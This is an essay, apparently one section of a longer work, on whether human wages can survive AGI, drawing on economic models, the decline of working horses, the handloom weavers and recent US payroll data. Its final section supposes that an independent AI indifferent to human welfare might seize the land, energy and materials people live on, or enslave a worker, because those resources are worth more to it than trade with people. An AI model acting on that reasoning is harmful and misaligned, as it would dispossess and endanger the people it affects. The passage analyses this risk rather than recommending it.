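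Restrepo models an economy that no longer needs people, and finds that total wages are at least as high as before AGI. He divides work into bottlenecks, such as producing energy and food, which growth depends on, and supplementary work, such as arts and crafts, which the economy can grow without. In his model, AI eventually takes over all the bottlenecks. Each extra unit of compute then adds as much output as the last, so compute keeps its value, and so does human labor that frees compute for other uses.

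Wages in his model stop growing while the rest of the economy keeps growing. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and all the world's computers about 10^21, the equivalent of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. In the long run, computers might perform 10^54. People would then receive a vanishingly small share of income, though each might still earn more than today. For example, if output grew a hundredfold while labour's share fell from 60 percent to 1 percent, total pay would still rise by two thirds.

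### The race between automation and investment

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can collapse even without a fixed factor. Work consists of tasks of varying complexity, and machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. While plenty of tasks still need people, workers concentrate on those, and wages stay above the rental price of a machine. Once too few of those tasks are left to employ everyone, some workers have to take tasks that machines can also do, and everyone's wage falls to that rental price.

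Wages can rise for a long time before they fall. In one example, with ten units of machinery per worker, wages climb until machines can do roughly 80 percent of tasks. By the time machines can do 91 percent, wages are about 85 percent below their peak. Workers whose pay had risen through most of that process would have had little reason to expect the drop.

Investment pushes wages up, because more machinery makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh simulate the combined effect of automation and investment in four scenarios. If the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1 percent a year, output and wages both grow by about 2 percent a year indefinitely. If machines take over all tasks within 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before automation is complete. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, a burst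 of automation is followed by a long tail of harder tasks, and wages collapse but start to recover in about the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

Their long-run formula applies only if some tasks always remain for people. With the numbers from the simulations, wages grow fastest when the share of human-only tasks shrinks by 9 percent a year. Faster automation slows wage growth, and above 18 percent a year, wages fall to the machine level and stay there.

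Wages can collapse and still cover the cost of living. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, the wage falls from about 1.4 units of output at the start to 0.5 after full automation, a loss of nearly two thirds. A worker who earned $100 a day would then earn about $36. The exact figure means little, because Korinek and Suh assume for convenience that a worker and a unit of machinery are equally productive at every automated task. Their model is better evidence that wages can fall suddenly than that they will fall below subsistence.

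Interest rates explain much of the disagreement with Caselli and Manning, who hold them constant. In the AGI simulations, the yearly return on machinery (before wear and tear) rises from about 16 percent to 50 percent, and workers lose because investors can earn more elsewhere. Suppose a worker with *k* units of tools produces √*k* and keeps half of it. If investors can earn 10 percent elsewhere, they will provide 25 units of tools, and the worker earns 2.5. If fully automated factories start to offer 50 percent, investors will leave the worker only 1 unit of tools, and the wage falls to 0.5, even though the worker is as skilled as before and there is no shortage of land. Caselli and Manning acknowledge that a higher interest rate could lower wages. They see no clear reason why technology would raise the rate, but factories that can run without people could do so.

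Korinek and Suh's model no longer produces the hopeful outcome once it includes a fixed factor, meaning a resource such as land or minerals whose supply cannot grow. If that factor earns 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years even in the slow-automation scenario, and after 25 years people earn no more than machines. The fixed supply makes further investment less and less worthwhile, so investment eventually falls behind automation, however slowly automation proceeds.

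### The case from history

Optimists see little sign of such a collapse in the past. Machines have taken over nearly all the tasks that people did in 1800, yet workers have continued to receive roughly half or more of national income. When machines make one product cheaper, customers have money left to spend on other products, which creates work elsewhere. Machines also make the people who use them more productive, and new industries need new kinds of workers.

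Recent research supports the optimists for now. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that wages are highest at a certain labour share of income, which depends on how much capital each worker has. When labour's share is above that level, automation lowers the share but raises wages. They estimate that the share is still above that level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, so further automation should raise pay. They also attribute 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in labour's share.

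But their result fits Korinek and Suh's model, in which automation first raises wages and later lowers them. If automation is still raising wages today, that does not show how close they are to their peak. Past automation also left plenty of work for people, which AGI by definition would not. New industries may protect workers less than they seem to. Korinek and Suh point out that even a new job such as writing instructions for AI consists of familiar steps, like deciding what one wants, reading the result and judging whether to try again. An AI that can do all of these steps can do the new job as soon as it exists.

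The growth of the labour market gives optimists a more direct precedent. Over three centuries, population growth, better transport and modern communications have made ordinary workers compete with vast numbers of other people, many of them better at everything. Ordinary workers still became much richer, because their new competitors also brought new ideas and wanted things that ordinary workers could supply.

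This is good evidence that more capable competitors don't necessarily make anyone poor, and that more workers don't always mean lower wages. However, each of those competitors took about twenty years to raise and needed as much food as anyone else, so they could not work for less than a person needs to live on for long. An AI worker can be produced as quickly as its hardware, and may cost far less to keep running than a person.

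Barnett's critics also question his decision to count AI as labour. Railways and power looms replaced workers too, they argue, and economists count them as capital, which normally raises wages. The critics expect people to move up into management, with programmers directing teams of AI programmers and many more people running their own businesses. But the effect on wages depends on whether an extra AI makes an extra person more useful or less, not on whether AI is called labour or capital. A loom that needed no weaver would have lowered weavers' pay under either label. People could plausibly find work in management while AIs coordinate badly, and in *Organizing Intelligence* good coordinators do well for a time. In the same model, AIs that learn to coordinate can form large firms that outcompete human ones, and people then lose their jobs suddenly instead of gradually.

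### Could people work for one another?

If nobody earned a wage, companies could still sell to the owners of the machines and to one another, as makers of chips, power stations and robots already do. This answers the objection, which many people raise, that mass poverty amid automation is incoherent because companies need customers.

People without wages would still matter as savers for a while. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy in which workers' savings help pay for automation, even as machines take over more of the work. Impoverishing workers would slow automation only until it earned enough to pay for its own expansion, a point the paper calls breakaway.

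People who cannot find work in the AI economy could perhaps work for one another. Bakers, builders and nurses could serve each other as they did before AI existed. Cheap AI products would not necessarily ruin this separate economy, because people who sell nothing to the AI economy would have no money to keep buying from it.

Restrepo bases his proof about total wages on this possibility. He imagines moving a small but representative group of workers into a "no-AGI zone", where they produce things the old way and make as much per person as they did before AGI. If they earned less than that outside the zone, moving them would increase total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so they must earn at least that much outside the zone.

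The proof assumes that skill and compute are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if the zone also needs another scarce input, such as land, because the zone would then have to compete with the AI economy for it.

The earlier land equation shows what happens in that case. Suppose people produced 100 units before AI, of which 60 went to workers and 40 to landowners. After the hundredfold increase in labour, rent on the same land rises from 40 to 634, while the human workers' total wages fall from 60 to 9.5. If the people own the land, they can ignore AI and go on producing 100, or they can rent the land to AI companies and live far better on the income.

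If they own none of the land, they have to rent it at the new price. Their best option is to rent 1 percent of what they used before. On that land they produce about 16 units, pay 6 in rent and keep 9.5, exactly what they could have earned from the AI economy. They gain nothing by leaving, because the high rent that makes their labour cheap outside the zone also applies inside it.

Restrepo replies that wages and rents together would still rise even when land is included, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". In the land equation, the total does rise, from 100 to about 643. But many people own no land, whereas everyone owns their own labour, and someone who lives by wages alone loses 84 percent.

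Tools and energy raise the same problem. A community that owns its workshops and solar panels can keep using them, but one that relies on outside investors has to match the return on automated factories, as in the example where the worker's tools shrank from 25 units to 1. Either community would also have to replace whatever wears out, and to buy the parts it cannot make, it would need to sell something.

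Growiec and colleagues describe a scenario in which AIs control their own income and respect human property, so that a human economy and an AI economy exist side by side. The human economy stays fairly stagnant and shrinks as a share of the whole, though inequality among people may remain limited. Growiec and colleagues warn that the two economies could come into conflict because both depend on the same planet's energy, land and minerals.

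## Horses and engines: a workforce that lost its value

Working horses are a clear case of a workforce whose labour stopped paying for its upkeep. According to Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2006), their number in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution. By 1924 fewer than 2 million were left. Clark notes that all of these horses could have stayed in work at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have covered their feed, let alone the breeding of their replacements.

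He brings in the horses to show that work for everyone does not guarantee a wage that covers the cost of living.

### Railways raised the demand for horses

The number of horses rose even as railways replaced them in long-distance haulage. The United States had 4.3 million horses and mules in 1840 and 27.5 million in 1910, according to census figures quoted on The Victorian Web. London had 11,000 horses in 1800 and 200,000 in 1900.

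A growing economy would have needed more horses anyway, but the railways caused part of the rise in demand. Trains could not reach people's doors, so goods still needed carts at both ends of the trip. Suppose a load that used to travel 100 miles by horse now goes 96 miles by train and 4 by cart. Each load needs 96 percent less work from horses, but if cheap transport increases freight more than 25-fold, horses have more work in total.

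Steam power made horses more valuable for most of the nineteenth century, and prices fit this account. *Horse drawn society*, by the history blogger richardjohnbr (2008), reports that the London and South Western Railway paid £44 10s for a horse in 1867 and £54 17s for the same type five years later, a rise of 23 percent. Britain's stock of heavy private carriages also grew, from 30,000 in 1840 to 120,000 in 1870.

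### How engines took over, one job at a time

Steam engines were a poor replacement for horses away from the rails. According to William White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, steam tractors could weigh more than 30,000 pounds, sank into wet soil and sometimes exploded. Petrol engines were smaller and safer, and they replaced horses first in towns and then on farms.

*Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) gives the fullest American figures. The number of horses off the farm fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925. On farms, horses and mules peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960. The farm decline took longer because early tractors could do only some of a horse's jobs.

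| Farm work | Machine that could do it | Available from |
|---|---|---|
| Ploughing | Fordson, the first mass-produced tractor | 1917 |
| Weeding between rows of growing crops | Farmall, a lighter tractor with high ground clearance | 1924 |
| Hauling loads | Tractors with rubber tyres | 1932 |
| General work on one-horse farms | Smaller, cheaper tractors of the Farmall type | 1934 |

A farmer who bought a tractor usually kept some horses. In 1940 about 23 percent of American farms had a tractor, and four-fifths of those still had horses or mules. Most farms could not do without these animals until the early 1940s.

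Britain's towns seem to have lost their horses first too. Vision of Britain's *Generalised Categories for Horses as reported by the Agricultural Census* gives 1.09 million horses in farm work in 1901, at most a third of Clark's total, and 0.78 million in 1931. Most of the horses that had gone by 1924 must therefore have worked off the farm. Some of the decline was due to the First World War, in which Britain lost over 484,000 horses, according to richardjohnbr. But breeders could have replaced those within a few years if horses had still been worth breeding.

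### Why owners stopped breeding

An owner who already has a horse compares the value of its work with the cost of feed and care. A breeder also has to recover the cost of raising a foal until it can work, at about three years old. Suppose feed and care cost $80 a year, raising a foal costs $200, and the horse then works for ten years. Leaving interest aside, breeding pays only if the horse's work is worth at least $100 a year. If competition from engines lowers that to $90, owners still profit from keeping the horses they have, but nobody breeds replacements. Below $80, keeping a horse loses money too.

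Olmstead and Rhode measure the incentive to breed by dividing the price of a grown horse by the cost of raising one. They call this ratio "Dobbin's q", after Tobin's q, the ratio of an asset's market price to the cost of reproducing it. In the example, a horse that does $90 of work a year and costs $80 a year to keep earns $10 a year, or $100 over its working life. Raising it costs $200, so the ratio is 0.5. They estimate that a lasting 10 percent fall in the ratio reduced breeding by about 7 to 9 percent. By 1931, American breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million foals a year needed to keep numbers steady. The average age of working horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935.

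Horse breeding collapsed while tractors were still rare. Only 7.4 percent of American farms had a tractor in 1925, but the real price of a grown horse had fallen to less than half its 1915 level. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, where 1.3 percent of farms had tractors, horse prices had halved in five years. The slump in farm prices after 1920 probably contributed, but northern farms and cities were also selling off their horses, and Caterpillar dealers in California even shipped trade-in horses to the South. The value of a horse's work could therefore collapse even where few farms had tractors.

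Falling prices also kept horses competitive for longer. Many studies of farm costs found little difference between horses and tractors over several decades. Olmstead and Rhode explain that the costs stayed close because horses and their feed kept getting cheaper. Employment figures for people could likewise hide a fall in the value of their work if workers kept their jobs by accepting lower and lower pay.

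In the United States, horse numbers fell mainly because owners did not replace the animals that died. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered only 19,000. Many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor, partly out of affection. British horses fared worse. An animal charity's 1952 report, quoted in Jane Badger Books' *The Saving of the Railway Horse*, put the number of farm horses slaughtered since 1939 at 719,500.

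### The land that fed them

A grown farm horse ate about three acres of crops a year. American horses and mules needed 93 million acres of cropland at the peak in 1915 and only 5 million by 1960. They had also grazed about 80 million acres of pasture, most of which later went to dairy cows and beef cattle. David Edgerton (2008) estimates that horses took up about a third of farmland in Britain and the United States at their peak. Once an engine could do the work, feeding a horse meant giving up milk, meat or grain that people would buy.

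Tractors burned fuel from underground and freed farmland, which probably lowered crop prices, and feed became cheaper. Horses were still replaced, because the value of their work fell faster than the cost of keeping them. People might have a harder time than horses did in this respect, because a growing AI economy could compete with them for land and energy.

### From horses to people

Wassily Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor of production, as horses had on farms. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee (2015) take up the comparison in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* They point out that horse numbers had grown throughout the age of railways and telegraphs, so someone in the early 1900s could have dismissed fears for the horse as confidently as economists often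 dismiss fears of mass unemployment. Economists say these fears rest on the "lump of labour fallacy", the mistake of thinking that there is only a fixed amount of work to do.

They also reject the argument that people will always have work because human wants are unlimited. Demand for transport grew enormously during the twentieth century, but engines, not horses, met it.

Demand for a kind of labour can rise for decades and then fall, as it did for horses. This doesn't show that the same will happen to people, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee think Leontief missed several important differences between people and horses. Some of these differences affect what human labour is worth, while others affect what people own and how much power they have, and could protect people even if their labour were worth very little.

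### Differences that affect wages

People are far more versatile than horses, but learning a new trade protects their wages only while AI cannot learn it more cheaply. In a comment on Bayesian Investor's *Farewell to Alms* (2007), a review of Clark's book, a reader objected that horses can be retrained for only a narrow range of jobs. The reply was that nobody can easily predict how adaptable people will prove. Horses did change jobs to some extent, as railways replaced stagecoaches and towns needed more horses for cabs and omnibuses. This helped them only until engines could do those jobs too.

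Clark attributes people's success so far to dexterity and social skill, which horses lacked and machines could not cheaply supply. Writing in 2006, when computers were still poor at identifying objects, he warned that cheaper computing might eventually make even these skills worthless. In 2015 Brynjolfsson and McAfee expected human dexterity, common sense and creativity to keep people ahead in many jobs for at least another decade, which has now passed. They put more weight on customers' wish for human contact.

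Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *What About The Horses?* (2025) that engines were nearly perfect substitutes for horses, while AI is not a perfect substitute for people. He says engines were about a hundred times better than horses at everything, whereas an AI might do the work of 1,000 software engineers but of only two economists. People could then specialise in economics and produce more as AIs multiplied. He concedes that the price of what they produced might fall faster than their output rose.

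The history of the tractor does not support his view of horses. A Fordson could plough a field but could not weed between rows of growing maize, and Olmstead and Rhode describe horses and tractors as imperfect substitutes in these years. Suppose a tractor costs $1,000 a year and can do the ploughing of ten horses but the weeding of only four. A farmer will then pay at most $100 a year for a horse that ploughs and $250 for one that weeds. If a horse costs $150 a year to keep, tractors take over the ploughing and horses keep the weeding. If a better tractor can do the weeding of eight horses at the same cost, the farmer will pay at most $125 for a horse that weeds, and horses lose that work too. They still have a comparative advantage in weeding, but the farmer will no longer pay enough for it to cover the cost of keeping them.

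Critics of Tabarrok add that engines could be mass-produced. If only a few thousand tractors had been available, farmers would have bid up their price, saved them for the most valuable work and paid well for horses to do the rest. But factories could build another tractor wherever a horse cost more than the tractor time needed to replace it. American farms had about a million tractors in 1929 and more than 4.5 million in 1960. A horse takes about three years to reach working age, and people also take far longer to raise than AIs take to copy. Like Noah Smith's argument, Tabarrok's case for specialisation therefore works only if something limits the supply of AI.

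He also argues that new technology makes people more productive, whereas a horse cannot drive a tractor. But horses also gained from technology for a long time. American farming was already highly mechanised at the start of the twentieth century, as Edgerton points out, and horses pulled the machines. Manufacturers later redesigned those machines to run off a tractor's engine. The tractor made its driver more productive because it still required a driver, though no longer a horse. AI will help workers in the same way only while it still requires them.

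Tabarrok acknowledges that his argument isn't a mathematical proof. In his worst case, AI's intelligence stagnates while robots improve, so machines replace many workers without making society much richer.

### Differences in ownership and power

Horses owned nothing. If American horses had owned the 173 million acres of cropland and pasture that fed them, they could have kept eating no matter how little their work was worth. People can own land, company shares and AIs, but Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a population generally owns little more than 5 percent of the wealth.

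Horses were also not customers. Tabarrok notes that most of the extra income from mechanised farming and transport went to goods and services that horses could not provide. He expects people to own the AIs and spend much of their new wealth on things other people make. This would support wages only if the owners chose human work over cheaper AI work. People with neither wages nor property would have as little influence over what the economy produced as horses had.

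Ricardo's model assumes that workers own themselves, but a horse could not refuse to work or leave its owner. When railways made horses more valuable, the gain went to the people who bred and sold them. Free workers keep any rise in their wages, but their wages can still fall.

Owners also controlled breeding, and they bred fewer horses as the work disappeared, which kept down the number of unwanted horses. People do not usually have children to meet employers' demand for labour, so if wages fell below subsistence, the population would not have shrunk in advance, and billions of people would need another source of income.

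People can also vote for such an income. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point to Alaska, where two-thirds of voters approved a fund that now pays residents a yearly share of the state's oil revenue. They think voters might also restrict technologies that destroy jobs. The Horse Association of America tried something similar on behalf of horses. It campaigned against the tractor and blamed it for farm bankruptcies in the early 1920s, but farmers kept buying tractors. Unlike horse breeders, people who depend on wages are numerous enough to win elections. Their votes will protect them only as long as governments can tax or restrain whoever controls the AI.

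The last difference Brynjolfsson and McAfee give between people and horses is that people can revolt. That threat is strongest when rulers need people to run the economy and serve in the army, so it may weaken as machines take over both roles.

### Horses kept for pleasure

A 1999 survey counted 5.3 million horses and other equines in the United States, almost all of them kept for recreation. This was about a fifth of the number of horses and mules in 1910. Farms had just under 3 million in 1960, the low point, and a little over 3.2 million in 1999, so the recovery was smaller than a comparison with the 5.3 million total suggests.

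People who ride for pleasure want a horse, so a faster or cheaper engine is no substitute. This supports Brynjolfsson and McAfee's point about human contact, since some buyers may want a person however good the machines become. But people keep far fewer horses for recreation than they once did for work, and recreational demand came too late for the horses that engines displaced. Most horses today cost their owners money instead of earning it, so their keep depends on how rich their owners are and how much they like horses, and people in the same position would depend on someone else's goodwill.

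## What machines have done to human workers so far

Machines have been taking over human work for more than two centuries, and most workers have become much richer over that time. But some workers replaced by machines stayed poor for the rest of their working lives. David Ricardo, whose theorem underlies much of the hope about trading with AI, lived during one of the worst cases and changed his mind about machinery.

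### Ricardo on machinery

Ricardo at first believed that machines helped workers as well as owners. If a machine let the same workers make four times as many stockings, but people bought only twice as many, half the stocking makers would lose their jobs. Their employer would still have the money that had paid their wages and would still want to profit from it, so he would hire them to make something else. Workers would earn the same wages as before, and goods would cost less.

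In 1821 he withdrew this view in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He had assumed that anything that raised the owners' income would also raise total output, which supports the workers. He now thought that owners could gain while output fell.

His example is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 is in a stock of food and other necessaries that supports his workers for a year. In that year they produce £15,000 of new necessaries. The capitalist takes £2,000 as profit, a return of 10 percent on his capital, and has £13,000 left to employ them again.

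One year the capitalist has half of his workers build a machine worth £7,500 and the other half produce £7,500 of necessaries. He takes his usual £2,000 profit, which leaves £5,500 for wages. Counting the machine, he still owns £20,000. From then on, a smaller workforce and the machine produce £7,500 a year, enough to cover the wages and his profit. He is no worse off and has no reason to go back, but he can spend 58 percent less on wages.

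AI is unlikely to reduce total output in this way. A shorter example from the same chapter is closer to the modern worry. A farmer employs a hundred men and finds that he would get a bigger harvest if he replaced fifty of them with horses and fed the horses with the food that had gone to those men. He makes the switch, and the fifty men can lose even though the farm produces more. The horses are the new technology, and they compete with people for what the land can grow.

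Ricardo concluded that workers' hostility to machines was "not founded on prejudice and error", but he still opposed discouraging machinery. He wrote that inventions usually arrive gradually and that owners mostly pay for them with new savings, not with money already used for wages. He also expected that cheaper goods would let owners save more, and that those savings would soon employ more people than the machine had displaced. If a country rejected machines, he argued, its capital would move abroad and employ nobody at home. Capital that stayed would always employ someone, because people have to build and run the machines.

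That last argument fails if machines can build and run themselves. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) quotes an 1821 letter in which Ricardo recognised this. If machinery could do all the work that labour does, he wrote, "there would be no demand for labor". His theorem of comparative advantage suggests that people could still find buyers for their work, though perhaps for too little to live on.

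### The handloom weavers

Acemoglu and Johnson think the handloom weavers, who wove cotton cloth at home, probably influenced Ricardo. In 1817 he had rejected an argument much like the one he later adopted. He entered Parliament in 1819 and joined a committee on poor relief while weavers were protesting about their pay. That August the authorities used force to break up a demonstration of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester. But nobody has found direct proof of what changed his mind.

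Earlier machines had made the weavers prosperous. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and 300 by about 1795. Machines could not yet weave all this cheap yarn, so people had to. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017) estimates that the number of weavers grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Between 1793 and 1817 they earned almost twice what they would have if their pay had kept its old ratio to a building labourer's.

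Spinning machines put women who had spun yarn in cottages across rural England out of work, which Allen describes as the first large-scale technological unemployment. Without the wives' earnings, farm labourers' families could no longer afford white bread and beef, and lived on potatoes and porridge. Many former spinners took up weaving, however, and economists of the time concluded that machines did little lasting harm.

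William Horrocks's power loom of 1802, the first that could compete with handloom weavers, passed the thread across the cloth about 35 times a minute, while a good weaver averaged 65. But factories could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day and hire women, who earned less than the weavers. Another new machine prepared the yarn in advance, so one worker with an assistant could look after two looms.

Allen argues that the weavers' high pay hastened their replacement. By his estimate, Horrocks's loom could undercut them once it reached 33 passes a minute. If weavers' pay had kept its earlier ratio to building labourers' pay, a power loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to undercut them, a speed that inventors reached only shortly before 1822. In Ulster, where wages were lower, linen makers went on weaving by hand until workers became scarce in the 1850s. People who hope to live on the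 last few tasks that machines cannot do may earn very high pay for a time, but that pay is also a reason to automate those tasks.

Allen's figures show how quickly the power loom spread once it was good enough.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Cotton cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | Hundreds | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% |
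| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% |

The weavers' average pay fell from 240 old pence (£1) a week in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830, according to the wage series that Acemoglu and Johnson use. A parliamentary committee calculated that a week's pay would buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The weavers' working week also seems to have lengthened, from four days in the good years, by most accounts, to six days of 14 to 16 hours in the 1830s.

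These figures are rough. Weavers were paid by the piece, so their incomes varied a great deal, and those who petitioned Parliament had a reason to exaggerate. But observers with no sympathy for the weavers described the same decline.

Power looms probably explain only part of the fall in handloom weavers' pay. By 1820 their pay had fallen by 59 percent, but machines were weaving only a tenth of the cloth. Weaving was easy to learn, and the number of weavers had grown by 30 percent since 1806, so they were also competing with one another. Machines became decisive after 1820. By the mid-1820s a boy with two power looms could weave up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home. The price of cloth fell, and handloom weavers had to accept less for each piece to stay in business.

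The weavers' trouble would barely have shown in employment figures. There were still about 240,000 weavers in 1831, long after their pay had collapsed. The number then fell to 135,000 in 1839 and 3,000 in 1862. A weaver who was 20 in 1806 would have been 45 before it began to fall.

Most home weavers had few alternatives. Factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820 and preferred women and children, who cost less and were easier to control. Machines already did much of the spinning, no other industry was booming, and landowners had enclosed much of the common land that might have helped people return to farming. Some weavers also refused factory work when they could get it. In 1806 a weaver at home earned twice as much as a factory worker, but by 1820 the factory worker earned a quarter more. Those at home still chose their own hours and worked beside their families. The historian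 E. P. Thompson, whom Acemoglu and Johnson discuss, stressed the loss of this independence, which wage figures don't measure.

Allen finds that the weavers' earnings fell to "bare bones subsistence". By the middle of the century, building labourers in the same county earned three to four times as much.

Between 1820 and 1862, cotton factories added 326,000 workers, while handloom weaving lost 237,000. Total employment in the industry rose, but the new jobs went largely to people other than the weavers who had lost work. Even factory workers' real pay rose little between about 1820 and 1850.

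### Why wages rose in the long run

The later record is far better for workers in general. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) cites an estimate that a British building labourer earned 16 times the cost of subsistence in 1820 and 167 times in 2000. That is more than a tenfold increase, or about 1.3 percent a year.

Researchers calculate ratios of this kind by dividing the daily wage of an unskilled male building worker by the price of a day's basket of basic goods, according to Clio Infra, a database of historical statistics. The result depends heavily on the contents of the basket. Allen, using a different basket, puts the wages of Lancashire building labourers at no more than about four times subsistence before 1860. The growth in the ratio is therefore more informative than its starting level.

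Historians disagree about when wage growth began. Estimates of the rise in British real wages between 1815 and 1851 range from 21 to 51 percent, largely because historians make different assumptions about bread prices. Acemoglu and Johnson favour the lower figures and date steady growth from the 1830s. On any estimate, the weavers lost most of their income decades before workers in general became much better off.

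The usual explanation is that cheaper products leave customers with money to spend on other things, and new industries need new kinds of workers. Lower prices can also create work in the automated industry, because people buy more of the product and firms need more workers for the tasks the machine cannot do.

Suppose a roll of cloth takes ten hours of work, six for spinning and four for weaving. If a machine takes over the spinning, each roll needs only four hours of human work. Total human work increases if the lower price raises sales to more than 2.5 times their original level. If another machine then halves the weaving time, sales have to reach five times their original level to keep the same number of people employed. Once machines do all the weaving too, higher sales can't create any human work in making cloth, and everyone who used to make it needs a different job.

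New tasks have supplied many of those jobs. Brynjolfsson cites an estimate that 60 percent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. He also imagines that engineers in ancient Greece had automated every job of their time. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and almost free clay pots, but they would have been much poorer and less healthy than people today, because most modern wealth comes from products nobody had yet invented.

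Acemoglu and Johnson think new tasks raise wages more than cheaper products do. Cheaper products may raise wages, but owners tend to gain more than workers. New tasks give workers a central role in production again. Such tasks became widespread in Britain only after about 1850, which helps explain why the weavers' generation waited in vain for higher wages.

AGI could do both the old tasks and the new ones, so new products might no longer create work for people. Human wages would then depend on things like a shortage of computing power or customers who insist on a human worker. The past two centuries offer little evidence about how well these factors would support wages, because machines have never competed with people for every task.

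Acemoglu and Johnson add that higher productivity raises wages only if workers have enough power to claim a share. In the weavers' time, workers had no legal right to bargain together, and fewer than one man in ten could vote. Brynjolfsson expects automation to weaken workers again, because people the economy does not need have little to bargain with.

All three economists want companies and governments to favour AI that makes workers more capable over AI that replaces them. Brynjolfsson notes that American tax law instead encourages replacement. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term capital gains. Changing such incentives could keep people in work for longer while AI still lacks some abilities.

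### What has happened since ChatGPT

Some of the most detailed evidence on how current AI affects employment comes from American payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could help with or take over, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

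Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations now had 89 and the others had 110. The study's headline figure of 19 percent is the gap between the two, since 89 is 19 percent less than 110. It doesn't mean that 19 percent of young workers lost their jobs.

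Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by 6 percent, and employment grew by 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of widespread job losses. Employers were hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations, but those already working in them were no more likely than before to leave or lose their jobs.

The losses are concentrated in occupations where AI does tasks outright. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured this with data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Youth employment grew by about 10 percentage points less in occupations where the use of Claude to automate tasks was one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) higher. Where people used Claude mainly to help with their own work, young workers did not have a similar loss, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster.

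Today employment has diverged while base salaries have barely changed. This is almost the reverse of what happened to the weavers, whose pay collapsed while their numbers held up. One possible reason is that firms rarely cut salaries, while the price of a piece of cloth could fall from week to week. The payroll data also leave out bonuses and shares, so they could miss some of the change in pay.

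Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Young workers' employment differs by 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, but by 9 points once they adjust for how many graduates each occupation employs. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted education during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at replacing what people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education hides part of its effect.

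The pandemic also makes these trends harder to interpret, because exposed occupations boomed in 2020 and then fell back. But by November 2022 they had returned to roughly their earlier position relative to other occupations, and they kept declining for more than three years afterwards, so the end of the boom cannot explain the whole gap. Higher interest rates do not seem to explain it either. Remote work may be a better explanation, since a rival study of online profiles and job advertisements found that it accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis on their payroll data and still found a link with AI.

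A stronger reason for caution is that a large government survey shows a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in the survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than typical firms and employ more people in exposed occupations. However, the Stanford research institute SIEPR reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

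This evidence does little to settle the dispute about AGI. Good employment figures today fit both the optimists' view and Korinek and Suh's model, in which wages rise before they collapse. A further fall in entry-level hiring would also fit both, since partial automation has often hurt one group of workers while others prospered.

So far, growth in less exposed occupations has made up for most of the lost jobs, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll data has fallen by only about 2 percent. Many hand spinners similarly moved into weaving, which no machine could yet do profitably.

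## When taking pays better than trading

When handloom weaving lost its value, merchants paid the weavers less and eventually stopped buying their cloth. An independent AI that gave no weight to human welfare might do more than stop trading with people. It might also take the land, energy and materials they use, because it could use those resources for its own purposes.

### What a trading partner uses up

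In the designs-and-meals example, the AI gains 70 designs a day by buying ten meals from the human cook. At the lowest price the cook would accept, it gains 95. But an AI that only designs can make 10,000 designs in a ten-hour day. If the land, energy and materials that keep the cook alive could run a hundredth of another AI, they would yield 100 designs a day, and the AI would do better without the cook. Enslaving the cook would be only slightly more attractive than trading. An AI that took every meal beyond the three the cook needs would gain 170 designs a day, less than the 200 that a fiftieth of another AI could make.

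The AI compares what it gains by trading with people to what it could make from the resources they use. If people's work is worth less to the AI than the resources that sustain them, it gains more by taking the resources. The theorem of comparative advantage leaves out this comparison because it assumes that the AI's only alternative to trading with people is to leave them alone.

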